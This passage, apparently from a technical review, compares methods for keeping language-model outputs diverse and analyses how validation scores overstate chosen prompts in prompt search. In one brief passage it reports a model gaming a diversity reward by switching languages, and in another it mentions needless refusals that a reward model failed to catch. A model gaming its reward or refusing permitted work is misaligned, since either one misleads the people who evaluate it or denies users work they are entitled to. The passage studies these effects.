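$$r_{\text{DS}}(y) = \begin{cases} r(y) - \gamma \ln \pi_0(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct},\\ r(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

They define correctness $C(\pi)$ as the total probability of correct answers. Their measure of concentration is

$$\sigma(\pi) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{C(\pi)}\right)^2 - 1,$$

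which is the chance that two correct answers are the same, minus 1. A lower value means more diversity.

The main theorem compares differential smoothing with an entropy bonus when both policies must stay within the same distance of the starting policy. For any policy trained with the bonus, some setting of differential smoothing produces a policy that is at least as correct and at least as diverse. If $\gamma/\beta$ is the same for both, as in the table, the two policies have the same mix of correct answers, and the advantage of differential smoothing is in correctness. However, the theorem assumes that the reward of every possible answer is known during training. This removes selection bias, which the paper's analysis identifies as the cause of narrowing, so evidence that the method works in practice has to come from experiments.

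The version they tested, DS-GRPO, also makes rare wrong answers less likely. It subtracts $\gamma_p \ln \pi(y)$ from the advantage of a correct answer and adds $\gamma_n \ln \pi(y)$ to that of a wrong one, where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the samples. On Countdown it improved on GRPO by about 4% at every $k$. Across five mathematics benchmarks and several models with up to 8 billion parameters, pass@1 rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. The 6.7-point gain was on AIME 2024, where it amounts to two of the thirty problems.

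The comparison with the base model is less uniform. The table gives the lead over the base model in points:

| Training | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 | k = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +9.49 | +7.45 | +10.25 | +5.14 | −3.80 |
| DS-GRPO | +12.73 | +7.41 | +9.81 | +6.81 | +1.60 |

DS-GRPO beats the base model at every $k$. It also beats GRPO at the smallest and largest values of $k$, but GRPO is very slightly ahead at middle values. Gai and colleagues describe DS-GRPO, their method, as better at every $k$, which is inconsistent with this table. DS-GRPO is still clearly the better of the two for a team that draws one answer, or thousands.

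### DARLING's joint reward

DARLING, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, multiplies each answer's quality reward by its diversity within the group, as measured by the classifier described earlier. When the quality reward is 0 or 1, as in mathematics, a wrong answer gets no reward, so diversity increases the reward only for correct answers, as in differential smoothing.

For open-ended requests, the researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 user prompts, using a reward model to score quality. The table shows the length-corrected win rate against reference answers on AlpacaEval and the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, whose prompts have many acceptable answers. DivPO and GRPO-Unlikeliness are earlier methods that also encourage variety.

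| Training | 8B, win rate | 8B, distinct answers | 70B, win rate | 70B, distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 5.28 | 44.6 | 2.95 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7 | 2.08 | 73.3 | 2.31 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 4.34 | not reported | not reported |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6 | 3.53 | 69.5 | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 | 80.4 | 4.26 |

DARLING dominates the other four 8B policies on quality and variety. Those four form a Pareto front among themselves, on which every gain in quality reduces variety, so a developer who had only those four would reasonably conclude that the two goals conflict.

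Some of DARLING's quality gain comes from dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can amplify the reward model's noise. Making only that change to GRPO raised the 8B model's win rate from 48.7 to 52.6, more than half of DARLING's gain, and barely changed the number of distinct answers (2.28). The diversity reward accounts for the rest of the quality gain and nearly all of the gain in variety. Putting the quality and diversity rewards on the same scale and adding them worked about as well as multiplying them, giving a win rate of 53.2 and 5.23 distinct answers.

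The gain in variety may also be somewhat overstated, because DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human annotations as NoveltyBench's classifier. DARLING's policy was therefore optimised for something very close to the test metric, while plain GRPO's was not. On the hard prompts of another benchmark, ArenaHard, DARLING's win rate was 31.1 against 33.9 for GRPO. The error ranges overlap, but the result is a reason not to expect better quality everywhere.

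A program checks the final answers in the mathematics experiments, so these results don't depend on the NoveltyBench classifier. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained 4B and 14B Qwen3 base models and tested them on four sets of competition problems. DARLING's pass@1 was 3.5 points higher than GRPO's with the 4B model and 1.9 points higher with the 14B model, and its pass@128 was 7.6 and 10.2 points higher. On the hardest set, HMMT, the 4B model's pass@128 was 27.1 before training, 26.7 after GRPO and 39.2 after DARLING.

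The method of judging whether two responses are the same matters in training as well as in measurement. When the researchers rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of unusual meanings, the 4B model's pass@1 fell to 22.5, below GRPO's 23.4. The model had learned to switch to another language or comment on how hard the problem was, which made its wording unusual without producing new solutions.

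### Moving along a front and shifting it

Comparing two models at one temperature setting can't establish that a method has removed the trade-off between quality and diversity. A model with higher quality and lower diversity may only be at a different point on the same front, which the other model could reach if its temperature were lowered. A fair comparison tests both models over a range of temperatures and plots quality against diversity for each. If one curve lies above and to the right of the other, the method has shifted the front.

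Li, Zhang and colleagues ran this test at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. Raising the temperature gave each model more distinct answers but lower quality, so DARLING training did not remove the trade-off. But at both 8B and 70B, DARLING's curve lay beyond those of GRPO and the untrained model, so neither could have matched it with a different temperature in that range. This is stronger evidence than the table of single scores, although both axes use NoveltyBench's own measures.

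Lamont and colleagues shifted a Pareto front without training. Their method, ODD, generates sixteen answers together and adjusts each one at every step so that its predicted words differ from those of the answers before it. The adjustment is weaker when the model is less confident in the words it has already chosen, which limits incoherent text. ODD adds about 4 to 6% to the running time. The table gives pass@16 in percent on HumanEval and on 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

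| Strength of the push | HumanEval, T = 0 | HumanEval, T = 1 | HumanEval, T = 2 | GSM8K, T = 0 | GSM8K, T = 1 | GSM8K, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary sampling) | 19.5 | 42.7 | 7.7 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 76.5 |
| 16 | 41.5 | 51.3 | 33.7 | 74.6 | 84.2 | 83.1 |
| 128 | 38.4 | 46.3 | 38.5 | 79.0 | 87.6 | 87.5 |

On HumanEval, ODD at strengths up to 16 raised pass@16 without lowering pass@1, which shifted the Pareto front. On GSM8K, it raised pass@16 above the levels that ordinary sampling reached at any of the five temperatures tested, but pass@1 fell. There, ODD extended the front with new trade-offs without improving on the existing ones. These new trade-offs suit a team that can check sixteen answers, but not one that shows users a single answer.

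The difference probably arises because the model's temperature-0 answer is right on 61% of the GSM8K problems but only 19.5% of the HumanEval ones. Pushing later samples away from an answer that is usually wrong does little harm.

With enough samples, ODD's benefit on GSM8K disappears. Across all temperatures and repeated runs, which gave 640 answers per problem, ordinary sampling solved 198 of the 200 problems at least once, and ODD solved between 192 and 197, depending on its strength. On HumanEval, ordinary sampling solved 110 of 164 problems, and ODD at strength 16 solved 129. Strength 16 was the best of six tested on these same problems, so its lead is likely to be somewhat smaller on new ones.

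### Asking for different answers

Another way to get variety is to ask for it in the prompt. Verbalized Sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, prompts the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. The program then draws from that list. The model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so later answers can differ without relying on unlikely words. Zhang and colleagues report 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a direct prompt in creative writing, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

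The probabilities matter when a question has only one right answer. If a model must give five different answers to such a question, at least four are wrong, so picking one uniformly at random is right at most a fifth of the time. If the model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the program samples using the stated probabilities, accuracy is 90%. The method therefore protects correctness only as far as those probabilities are accurate.

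Where many answers are acceptable, the probabilities that Verbalized Sampling asks for seem to add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers, and measured the share of the possible answers covered by up to 100 responses. With an 8B Llama model, Verbalized Sampling covered 93.8% and the plain request 92.4%. With GPT-4o, they covered 87.2% and 92.8% respectively. Geng and colleagues likewise found that asking for a list often beat Verbalized Sampling and the other earlier methods they tested. They suggest this is because they tuned the list length and drew up to 512 answers per prompt, whereas earlier work drew 8 to 32.

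If a model lists too many options, they become poor or repetitive, and separate lists tend to contain the same items. Geng and colleagues designed Gacha Decoding to address these problems. For a story, the model first names the decisions to make, such as setting and narrator. It lists options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one. The model then lists options for the next decision based on that choice, and continues until it has a plan for the story. Each choice leads to different later options, so a few short lists can produce a very large number of stories.

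With Claude Opus 4.8 and 256 answers per chat prompt, Gacha gave 7.1 times the diversity of ordinary sampling among good enough answers. About 55 Gacha answers were as diverse as 256 from lists. That comparison counts only finished answers, and each Gacha answer also needs text for the lists and the plan, so the saving in generated text is smaller. When the model picked from its own lists instead of using the random number generator, it favoured options near the middle, and the diversity score on chat fell from 10.6 to 5.3.

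Across five Qwen 3.5 models, those that were better at following instructions gave less varied answers to chat and image prompts under ordinary sampling. Gacha Decoding reversed this familiar pattern, so the loss of diversity in more capable models is partly due to how people sample from them.

The evidence on quality is less complete than the evidence on diversity. Geng and colleagues' main score excludes answers below the 95% threshold, so it doesn't measure how many answers a method lost. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite two broad evaluations in which prompts for diversity often lowered quality. A team can settle the question for its own task by recording both mean correctness and the diversity of the correct answers for every prompt.

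Changes to the prompt and to the weights can also be combined. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) resets some layers of a trained model to their state before post-training. On open-ended questions, this gave the highest diversity of the methods compared in all three model families while keeping precision high. The advantage remained when every model used the same Verbalized Sampling prompt.

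## Why the chosen candidates look better than they are

Nearly every search described so far ends by keeping the candidates with the best validation scores. A high score comes partly from quality and partly from luck in which items the validation set contains, so picking the highest scores favours lucky candidates as well as good ones. The chosen candidates are therefore worse, on average, than their validation scores suggest. This happens even if every score is an unbiased estimate and the developers follow the usual procedure.

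### The best of sixteen equal prompts

Suppose a team has sixteen prompts, each with a true accuracy of 0.70, and scores them on 100 items. Each score is an average of 100 right-or-wrong results, so its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100}} = 0.046,$$

or 4.6 points. Some prompts will score above 0.70 and some below, and the team picks the highest. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score is on average $\kappa_{16}$ standard errors too high, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Since $\kappa_{16}$ is about 1.77, the winner's inflation (its validation score minus its expected score on fresh items) averages 8.1 points. The team sees an accuracy of 0.78 and gets 0.70.

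| Equally good prompts | $\kappa_K$ | Inflation, 100 items | Inflation, 400 items | Inflation, 100 items, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 8.1 |

Using four times as many items halves the inflation. Adding candidates increases it slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln K}$, where $K$ is the number of candidates. This common approximation is much too high for small pools. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, where the correct value is 1.03.

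The last column is closer to practice because all the prompts are scored on the same items. If the validation set happens to contain many hard items, every score falls. This shared error doesn't affect which prompt is chosen, so only the remaining error inflates the chosen prompt's score. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

This effect is usually called the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. The first name comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which showed that anyone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed. The second comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

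The winner's score is most inflated when the candidates are equally good, because the winner is then the one with the largest error in its favour. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper on the optimizer's curse shows how the inflation shrinks for three options as the gaps between their evenly spaced true values widen. It is 0.85 standard errors when the options are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard error apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 92%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation, so the curse is more persistent than that figure implied.

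De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, study $K$ models scored on one validation set and derive the expected maximum exactly for normal errors, including correlated ones. They call selection bias a small-sample problem that becomes negligible once a leader has emerged. That is reasonable if one candidate really is better, but when the candidates are equally good, no lead is secure, and by their formula the average inflation falls only with the square root of the number of items. In the example, the inflation would still be 2 points with 1,600 items.

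The winner's score can be inflated even when the team has picked the best candidate. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares the winner's score with the winner's own true value and with the true value of the best candidate available. The first gap is inflation as defined here. Subtracting the second gap from it gives regret, the performance lost by not picking the best. If the winner scores 0.78 but is really worth 0.70, and the best candidate is worth 0.73, inflation is 8 points, the second gap is 5, and regret is 3. With sixteen equally good prompts, regret is zero, and the team is wrong only about how good its prompt is.

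### Hu and Tang's selection model

A prompt-improvement loop compares each rewrite with the current prompt. Hu and Tang model one round of such a loop, in which a language model proposes $K$ rewrites and the program scores them all on the same items. They write the measured gain of rewrite $k$ as

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k.$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the rewrite's true gain, which varies across rewrites with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The term $c$ is an error that all the rewrites share, because each is compared with the same current prompt on the same items. If the current prompt scored above its true level by chance, every measured gain comes out too low. The term $\eta_k$ is the rewrite's own error, with standard deviation $e_\eta$. In this model, all three terms are normal and independent.

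The best-measured rewrite leads the average rewrite by $\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}$ on average. Only a fraction $s^2/(s^2+e_\eta^2)$ of this lead is real. The measured gain therefore exceeds the true gain by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\Delta_{\hat k}-\Delta_{\hat k}\big] = \kappa_K\,\frac{e_\eta^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}} + \mathbb{E}[c],$$

where $\hat k$ is the winner and $\mathbb{E}[c]$ is zero on fresh items.

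If sixteen rewrites share half the variance of a 4.6-point error, $e_\eta$ is 3.2 points. When the rewrites are all equally good, $s$ is zero and the formula gives the 5.7 points in the table. When their true gains also vary by 3.2 points, the winner leads the average by 8.1 points, and half of that lead is real. In their runs with Qwen models, Hu and Tang found that 44 to 60% of the error variance in the gains belonged to the individual rewrites and the rest was shared, so an even split between individual and shared variance is realistic.

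This describes the best rewrite of a round, whether or not the loop accepts it. Greedy loops accept it only if the measured gain is positive, and that condition adds more bias when most rewrites are harmful. Suppose a single rewrite is 4.6 points worse than the current prompt and the standard error of the measured gain is also 4.6 points. The loop accepts the rewrite 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard errors, or 7.0 points, so the average recorded gain is about 2.4 points, although accuracy fell by 4.6.

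A loop can even make a prompt steadily worse while its validation results suggest progress. Suppose each round tests four rewrites, all 2 points worse than the current prompt, on a fresh validation set, with shared and individual errors of 3.2 points each. At least one rewrite looks like an improvement in 63% of rounds, and accuracy falls by about 1.3 points per round. Hu and Tang call this a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Larger validation sets make such false acceptances rarer, and more rewrites per round make them more common.

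Chance error in the starting prompt's score also affects the reported gain. Suppose a prompt with a true accuracy of 0.70 happens to score 0.66, and the search replaces it with one that scores 0.80 but has a true accuracy of 0.72. The final prompt's score is inflated by 8 points, but the gain is overstated by 12, because the reported gain is 14 points and the real one is 2. These two errors are equal on average only if the starting prompt's score is right on average.

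Developers can use the same arithmetic to check a real search. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA and SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions and keeps an edit only if the validation score rises. They took the item-by-item score differences between each selected candidate and its starting point, centred them on zero, and simulated the best of $k$ candidates with no real advantage. For SkillOpt on a set of mathematics problems, with 20 evaluations on 50 items, the median simulated gain from noise alone was 6.2 points. The search's actual validation gain was 6.0 points, but its gain on test items was only 0.4. For GEPA on the same benchmark, with three candidates and 100 items, the validation gain was also 6.0 points. This was above the simulation's 95th percentile of 4.9, and most of the gain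 remained on the test set.

The simulation assumes that every candidate is as good as the starting point, but candidates are often worse. In another SkillOpt run, the median gain from noise was 5.9 points, but the search found a gain of only 0.8. Twenty candidates as good as the starting point would almost always have produced a larger gain, so most of the edits were probably harmful. The edit that the search accepted lowered the test score by 6.2 points.

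### A front made of noise

Suppose the sixteen prompts, which all have a true accuracy of 0.70, each have a different cost, and the team knows these costs exactly. The cheapest prompt then dominates all the others, so the true Pareto front is a single point.

The validation set will usually show something else. A prompt joins the measured front if it outscores every cheaper prompt. The $k$-th cheapest prompt does this when it has the highest score among the first $k$, and because the prompts are equally good, the probability is $1/k$. The expected number of front members is

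$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{16} \approx 3.4,$$

so on average 2.4 prompts are on the front that don't belong there.

Their scores are also too high by different amounts. The $k$-th cheapest prompt is on the front only if it has the best of $k$ scores, so its inflation is $\kappa_k$ standard errors:

| Position by cost | Chance of joining the front | Average measured accuracy if it joins | True accuracy | Inflation in points |
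|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 1 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2nd | 1/2 | 0.726 | 0.70 | 2.6 |
| 4th | 1/4 | 0.747 | 0.70 | 4.7 |
| 8th | 1/8 | 0.765 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| 16th | 1/16 | 0.781 | 0.70 | 8.1 |

So noise alone produces a curve on which accuracy seems to rise with cost, steeply at first and then more slowly, as people expect of a real trade-off. A team that requires an accuracy of 0.75 will often find a prompt that appears to reach it, and will pay more for every call without gaining accuracy.

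More validation items flatten the curve but don't reduce the number of false members, which depends only on the order of the scores. The order of sixteen equally accurate prompts is random however many items the team uses. Shared errors don't change the number of false members either. Hypervolume is also too high, by an average of 8% in the example, assuming equally spaced costs and a reference point at zero accuracy and one step beyond the highest cost.

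Some of the accuracy gains along the fronts that Câmara and colleagues reported for MOPrompt may come from choosing prompts that scored well by chance. Their search scored about a hundred prompts on 100 film reviews. If every prompt had a true accuracy of about 82%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best would still have scored about 7 points higher than a typical one. The largest rise along any of their four fronts was 6 points. The longer prompts may still be more accurate, but validation scores like these aren't enough to show it.

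If true accuracy rises with cost, expensive prompts can reach the front by being more accurate, with less help from chance, so the inflation shrinks. It remains largest on the parts of the front where many candidate prompts are similar in quality.

### Several noisy metrics

Developers can often measure cost almost exactly, which is unusual for a metric. Measured diversity, for example, has its own sampling error. Suppose the sixteen prompts are equally diverse as well as equally accurate, and the measurements of the two metrics have independent errors, each with a standard error of 4.6 points. The measured front still has 3.4 members on average, because the ranking by measured diversity is as arbitrary as the ranking by cost was.

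The front member with the highest diversity got there by luck, so its measured diversity is 8.1 points too high on average, while its accuracy is about right. For the member with the highest accuracy, accuracy is 8.1 points too high on average and diversity is about right. A member that ranks fourth on diversity has scores that are too high on both metrics, by an average of 3.5 points on diversity and 4.7 on accuracy. A plot of these scores shows diversity falling as accuracy rises, although all the prompts have the same true diversity and the same true accuracy.

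Errors on different metrics can be correlated because the metrics are usually computed from the same sampled answers. If a model happens to repeat a correct answer more often than usual, measured accuracy rises and measured diversity falls. Negatively correlated errors like these put more prompts on the Pareto front, while positively correlated errors put fewer on it.

Fronts grow with the number of metrics even when the candidates are equally good. With independent errors, on average 3.4 of the sixteen equal prompts are on the front for two metrics, 6.5 for three, 9.5 for four and 11.9 for five. A front that contains most of the candidates is therefore weak evidence that they offer different trade-offs.

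*Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) describes three kinds of mistake. An error of inclusion puts a dominated candidate on the front, and an error of exclusion leaves out a candidate that belongs there. An error of selection happens when the front is right but wrong scores lead the user to pick a member that suits them less than another.

In the running example of prompts A to E, C dominates E but is only 2 points more accurate. If the accuracy scores have independent standard errors of about 4.6 points and the diversity scores are exact, E will appear on the measured front by mistake more than a third of the time. If both metrics are noisy, the measured front can also omit a prompt that belongs on it.

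Measured fronts can extend beyond what is attainable, so the usual ways of scoring a front reward noise. Branke shows this on one invented set of solutions using R2, a measure that averages the best available utility over many possible preferences, with lower values being better. Raising the noise from 0.01 to 0.2 lowered R2 from 12.7 to 7.1, as if the set had improved greatly. Branke's corrected version lets each imagined user choose by the noisy scores but counts the true value of what they chose. With the same increase in noise, the corrected R2 rose from 13.0 to 13.4, so the users were slightly worse off.

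### What reuse adds

A team can get a guarantee for the whole front if it fixes its candidates before looking at any validation score. Suppose there are $K$ candidates and $m$ metrics, and each score is an average over $n$ independent items of values between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that one score misses its true value by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. There are $Km$ scores, so the chance that any of them misses by that much is at most $2Km\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated error probability $\delta$ gives

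$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2Km/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 200 candidates, two metrics, 300 items and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 12.7 points. There is a 95% chance that all the candidates' scores on both metrics are within 12.7 points of their true values, so the guarantee covers whichever candidate the team picks from the front, however it chooses.

The margin is wide because it allows for the worst case. Under the earlier assumptions, the best of 200 prompts that all have a true accuracy of 0.70 would score an average of 7.3 points too high on 300 items. The number of candidates has little effect on the margin, since a hundred times as many would raise it only to 15.4 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points, however, would require about 1,900 items.

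Prompt searches score some prompts, keep the best, and build the next prompts from them, so the candidates are not fixed in advance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that correcting for many comparisons is easy when the candidates are known and independent of the validation set. The correction no longer applies once later candidates depend on earlier results from the same set. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the consequence in machine-learning competitions, where a team's score on the public leaderboard can keep rising while its model's true performance does not improve.

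Reusing a validation set across rounds inflates scores more than choosing from a fixed pool does when later candidates inherit chance gains from earlier ones. If a phrase happens to help on several validation items, the search keeps it, and rewrites built on it start with the same advantage on those items. If the errors in later rewrites were instead unrelated to earlier results, a loop with four rewrites in each of 20 rounds would amount to picking the best of 80, and the arithmetic for a fixed pool would apply.

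Adam Smith's *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives an example of how such luck can add up. An analyst has $n$ data points with random labels and many random features, none of which predicts the label. The analyst checks each feature's success rate, keeps the features that did better than 50%, and builds a classifier that takes their majority vote. The classifier is right half of the time on new data. On the data used to build it, its reported success rate is 55% when the number of checks is a tenth of $n$, and 67% when it equals $n$, because the vote combines the small amount of luck in each feature. A search that merges the successful parts of many prompts could inflate its validation score in a similar way.

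The error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$ for $k$ checks fixed beforehand. If the checks depend on earlier answers, it can grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is far larger when $k$ is large.

The more the search learns from the validation set, the more the chosen candidates' scores can overstate their quality. Dwork and colleagues show that if earlier results fit into a short description, only a limited number of next steps are possible, and a bound can cover them all. If the rewriting model in the loop with four rewrites in each of 20 rounds learns only which rewrite the program kept, if any, each round has five possible outcomes. The loop could then have scored any of about $5^{20}$ prompts, depending on earlier outcomes. Substituting that number for $K$, with one metric, 300 items and $\delta = 0.05$, gives a margin of 24 points, compared with 12 for a fixed pool of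 80 prompts. A developer who reads individual validation answers before revising a prompt gives the search much more information, which weakens the bound further.

Another approach is to use a bound that holds for every possible prompt at once, so the order of the search doesn't matter. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) derives such bounds. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are $50{,}000^{20}$ prompts of 20 tokens, and for two metrics and 300 items the margin is 61 points, which is too wide to be useful. The paper therefore also weights prompts by the probability a language model assigns them, which gives natural wording a tighter bound than gibberish. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) likewise warns that bounds without such information can be uninformative on small samples.

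These are worst-case limits, and ordinary development may overfit much less. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) found little concrete evidence of serious overfitting from reuse in popular benchmarks with many classes, and proved that extra classes lower the worst-case bias. This is somewhat reassuring, but prompt searches often use validation sets much smaller than those benchmarks.

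Reusing validation items can also make a loop less likely to accept rewrites. If the current prompt won through luck on those items, it keeps its lucky score, and new rewrites have to beat it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. In their model, the shared error $c$ then no longer averages zero, so the formula for a fresh set no longer applies. Lock-in could block harmful rewrites, but it could also block better ones.

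### When the metric is wrong

So far the metric has been right on average, and the errors have come from the limited number of items. A metric can also measure the wrong thing. A language model that grades answers may favour confident wording, for example, and give every confident prompt a few points too many. The measured score is then

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias of the metric} + \text{sampling error},$$

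and choosing the highest score favours both kinds of error. More items shrink only the sampling error.

Suppose the sixteen prompts are equally good, but the grader's bias varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the biases and sampling errors are normal and independent, the winner's score is too high by these amounts on average:

| Validation items | Total excess in points | Part due to sampling error | Part due to the grader's bias |
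|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.7 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| 400 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 1,600 | 5.7 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Unlimited | 5.3 | 0 | 5.3 |

The part of the overestimate due to the grader's bias grows with the number of items, because a more precise comparison is more likely to select the prompt that the grader overrates most. A fresh test set doesn't reveal this if the same grader scores it. With 1,600 items, the winner's score would fall by only 0.7 points on the test set, so the result would look trustworthy.

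*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large such errors can be in a different field. Researchers have used predictive models both to decide which city each refugee should go to and to estimate how many more refugees would find work as a result. In a simulation of this problem where no assignment could beat a random one, the usual method still estimated gains of around 60%.

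Using separate data to choose and evaluate candidates does not reliably stop the chosen ones from looking better than they are, because two models trained on different halves of the data can share the same bias. Bastani and colleagues construct one case in which the false gain persists even with unlimited data, because the model is too simple for the real process. In another, the bias comes from the technique that keeps a flexible model from overfitting. In both cases, the model can be accurate on its training data but wrong about the unusual decisions that the optimiser selects.

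Reward models for language models carry the same risk, because training may move a policy towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Scoring more questions with the training reward model would not have revealed the needless refusals that Lee and colleagues found, because the harmlessness scores would still have been high.

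## How much validation scores overstate in prompt search

In real searches, prompts differ in quality, later prompts are derived from earlier ones, and a search may try three candidates or ninety. This makes the overstatement harder to calculate than it is for sixteen equally good prompts. Hu and Tang have measured it in the most detail, and several smaller studies allow a rough check.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

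In Hu and Tang's main study, a small Qwen2.5 model does a task and rewrites its own instruction. The search starts from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model reads the current instruction and four examples it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The program scores them on the same validation items every round and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction.

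The tasks are TREC (sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer needed), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents) and GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. Hu and Tang pre-registered the design and five hypotheses before the first run. They ran each combination of model, task and validation-set size with eight random seeds. The table gives average inflation and the real gain over the starting sentence, in percentage points, measured on 600 test items.

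| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The final instruction's validation score exceeded its test accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 validation items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings, but not in the fourth, Banking77 (p = 0.058).

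The overstatement was clearest on Banking77 with 16 validation items. Over the search, the validation score rose by 12.5 points while test accuracy fell by 0.6 points, and four of the eight runs ended with lower test accuracy than the starting sentence. On TREC, the searches did improve test accuracy, but a small validation set produced a misleading score and left test accuracy 6 to 10 points lower than a larger set did.

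In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on 600 test items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace, depending on the model and task. When they picked each round's best rewrite by its score on 16 items, its real lead over the round's average was 1 to 51% of the lead measured on those items.

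Most of the inflation builds up early. With 16 validation items, it averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds and 13.6 over the last ten, after subtracting the starting sentence's error. Rewrites accepted in the first round overstated their gain by 9.1 points, while those that later replaced an already selected instruction overstated it by 5.2, compared with the 9.7 that the selection model gives for a fresh validation set. This fits lock-in, in which an instruction that scored well by chance is hard to beat on the same items.

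Lock-in may even protect a loop. In one exploratory comparison on TREC with 64 items, Hu and Tang drew a new validation set every round. The loop accepted about twice as many rewrites as it did with reused items (33 against 16 over three seeds), but its real gain was smaller (14.4 points against 21.3). The runs with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from, so this is only weak evidence for reuse.

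Validation scores stay inflated even with a better rewriting model. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the instructions for the 1.5B model, the real gains on TREC rose to between 26 and 33 points, but inflation with 16 items was still 14 to 22 points across the three tasks.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also measured two established optimisers. For GEPA, Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and the larger Qwen3.8-27B rewrote the prompts. Every scored answer counted against the budget, and the table gives average gains over the starting prompt after 1,000 scored answers, with five seeds.

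| Task | Validation items | Gain on validation items | Gain on test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| TREC | 64 | 24.4 | 19.3 |
| TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Banking77 | 64 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

On TREC, the gain measured on the 16 validation items was twice the actual gain. On Banking77, it was nearly 19 points, while the actual gain was about one point. These findings concern the scores that GEPA uses to choose prompts and don't undermine the gains that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA, which come from separate test sets.

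The overstatement of a prompt's gain also depends on the error in the starting prompt's validation score. On TREC with 16 items, the returned prompt's inflation was 14.1 points, but its gain was overstated by 19.6 because the starting prompt scored about 5.5 points too low on average. On Banking77, the starting prompt scored about 7 points too high, so the gain was overstated by 17.6 points, less than the returned prompt's inflation of 24.6. The starting prompt's error on a single validation set could be much larger. Across the five 16-item TREC sets, in runs with the other optimiser, its score ranged from 30 points too low to 7 points too high.

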